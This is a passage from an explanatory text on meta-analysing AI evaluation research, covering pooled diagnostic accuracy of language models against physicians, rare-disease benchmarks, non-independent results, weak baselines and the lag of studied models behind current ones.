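Takita and colleagues combined 83 studies published up to June 2024 and found that generative AI gave the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time (interval 47.0% to 57.1%). Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI (4.4 to 27.1). Non-experts were 0.6 points more accurate (−14.5 to 15.7), but that interval is wide enough that either they or the AI could be considerably more accurate, so the data don't show that AI matches non-experts.

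Only 17 of the 83 studies also tested physicians, so the comparison is partly between AI and physicians who diagnosed different cases. The statistical adjustments covered medical specialty and type of task but not case difficulty. The researchers judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because they used few cases, sometimes only six, and the models' training data was unknown. Egger's test also suggested selective publication (p = 0.045). *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* pooled 18 studies and likewise found that clinicians were generally more accurate, with an I² of 77%.

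For rare diseases, Nguyen and colleagues pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. Systems ranked the correct disease first 43.3% of the time (35.1% to 51.6%), with an I² of 99.6%. The reported variance implies a much wider range for accuracy in a new evaluation, from about 10% to 80%, so a hospital could not use the pooled figure to predict how a system would perform on its own patients.

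Accuracy depended more on the benchmark than on the system. Pooled accuracy was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, which has more diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. The accuracy of one system, DeepRare, ranged from 29% to 73% across the parts of one evaluation. Accuracy also depended on training data. Another system identified 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its training set and 7.0% when it was not.

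Four of the studies compared, on the same cases, a plain language model with one that could search for information or reason in several stages. The enhanced system scored higher in all four, by 4.5 to 36 points and by 22 on average. These within-paper differences are better to pool than accuracies, because the difficulty of the cases largely cancels out.

### Results that are not independent

The standard formulas treat every effect as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a paper reports ten comparisons, each with a standard error of three points, and their errors correlate at 0.8 because the same model answered similar questions. Treating them as independent gives their average a standard error of 0.9. The correct value is

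3 × √((1 + 9 × 0.8)/10) = 2.7

The paper would get about eight times the weight it deserves. Near-copies of models cause the same trouble on leaderboards.

The simplest remedy is to limit how many results each paper contributes. Nguyen and colleagues took at most one plain and one enhanced system per paper on the same benchmark, which discards data but is easy to check. Hölbling and colleagues took one effect per experiment, though five of their seven studies still supplied two effects each.

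A *multilevel model* keeps all the results and splits the variation into levels:

y = μ + u + v + e

Here μ is the average effect, u is a deviation shared by all the results in a paper, v is specific to one comparison, and e is sampling error. Ten similar comparisons from one paper share one value of u, so they can't outweigh nine other papers. The analyst still has to supply the correlations between sampling errors, which papers almost never report, and usually tries several plausible values.

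*Robust variance estimation* doesn't require knowing those correlations. It adds up the weighted errors within each paper and calculates the standard error from how much these totals vary between papers. This works well with dozens of papers but badly with a handful. For the three invented papers, the basic version gives a standard error of 3.2, which is below the random-effects value of 3.7 when it should be above it. Small-sample corrections help, but they produce very wide intervals.

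Both methods normally assume that different papers are independent, which is often false in AI research because many teams test the same model on the same public questions. If twenty papers run GPT-4 on GSM8K, they provide twenty sets of prompts and settings but only one model and 1,319 test problems. An analyst can add terms for the language model and the benchmark to the multilevel model if the data include enough of each. GPT-4 and GPT-4o supply 94% of the records in Park and colleagues' database, so no adjustment can turn those records into evidence about language models in general.

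### Missing standard errors and weak baselines

Many papers give accuracies without standard errors. Analysts can write to the authors for them, but Hölbling and colleagues did so for four papers and still could not use any of those papers. If a paper states how many items it used, the analyst can estimate the standard error from sampling error alone. This estimate leaves out variation between prompts and training runs, so it gives too much weight to large benchmarks. Pooling again with equal weights shows whether the conclusion depends on these estimates.

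A weak baseline is a worse problem, because pooling makes the inflated improvement look more certain. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of papers on document search. Dozens reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but the study found little evidence that search technology had improved over the period. Many of the new methods had beaten baselines that were worse than the median original entry in the competitions that supplied the test data.

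A meta-analysis can overstate progress when papers compare their methods with weak baselines. Suppose five papers each raise accuracy from 60% to 65% when the best existing system already scores 68%. Pooling them will give a precise gain of five points, with no heterogeneity and no sign of selective publication, even though the new methods score three points below the best system. Analysts can guard against this by recording the best published score on each benchmark at the time of each paper and repeating the analysis with only the papers whose baselines came close to it. That may leave few papers, and a strong score on one benchmark might come from tuning or leaked questions.

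### Outdated models

A meta-analysis can begin only after other people have published, so its evidence can come largely from older models. Most of the evidence in Takita and colleagues' March 2025 review concerned GPT-4, which featured in 54 of the 83 studies, and GPT-3.5, which featured in 40. Nguyen and colleagues drew 17 of their 19 results from papers published in 2025 or later, but 11 of the 19 used GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

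In medicine, the models that studies evaluate are getting older by the time the results are published. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a study to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints, so the most rigorous evidence was also among the most out of date. Half of the trials that named a model didn't specify the version.

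Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' lag more to the choice of model than to the length of the research. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, while 62% of all the trials used a discontinued family. However, a trial that started with GPT-3.5 when it was current and took two years to publish would also count as using a discontinued family, so slow research could still explain much of the lag. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of current families.

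*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used Epoch AI's index to measure the gap in capability instead of time. Across 12,668 papers in medicine, law, programming and other fields, the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best available at the time of testing. That is about eight months of progress at the rate since 2024. The estimate depends heavily on the test dates, which only 18.4% of the full texts state. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or under three months. Papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the true gap for the rest probably lies between the two figures.

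An analyst can partly account for differences between models by using each model's release date or capability as a moderator and reporting how the effect changes with it. If a technique's benefit shrinks steadily from older models to newer ones, that trend is more useful than the overall average. But extending the trend to the latest models means predicting beyond the data, and a new kind of training can break it, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Rerunning the original comparison on a current model is often quicker than waiting for enough new papers to pool.
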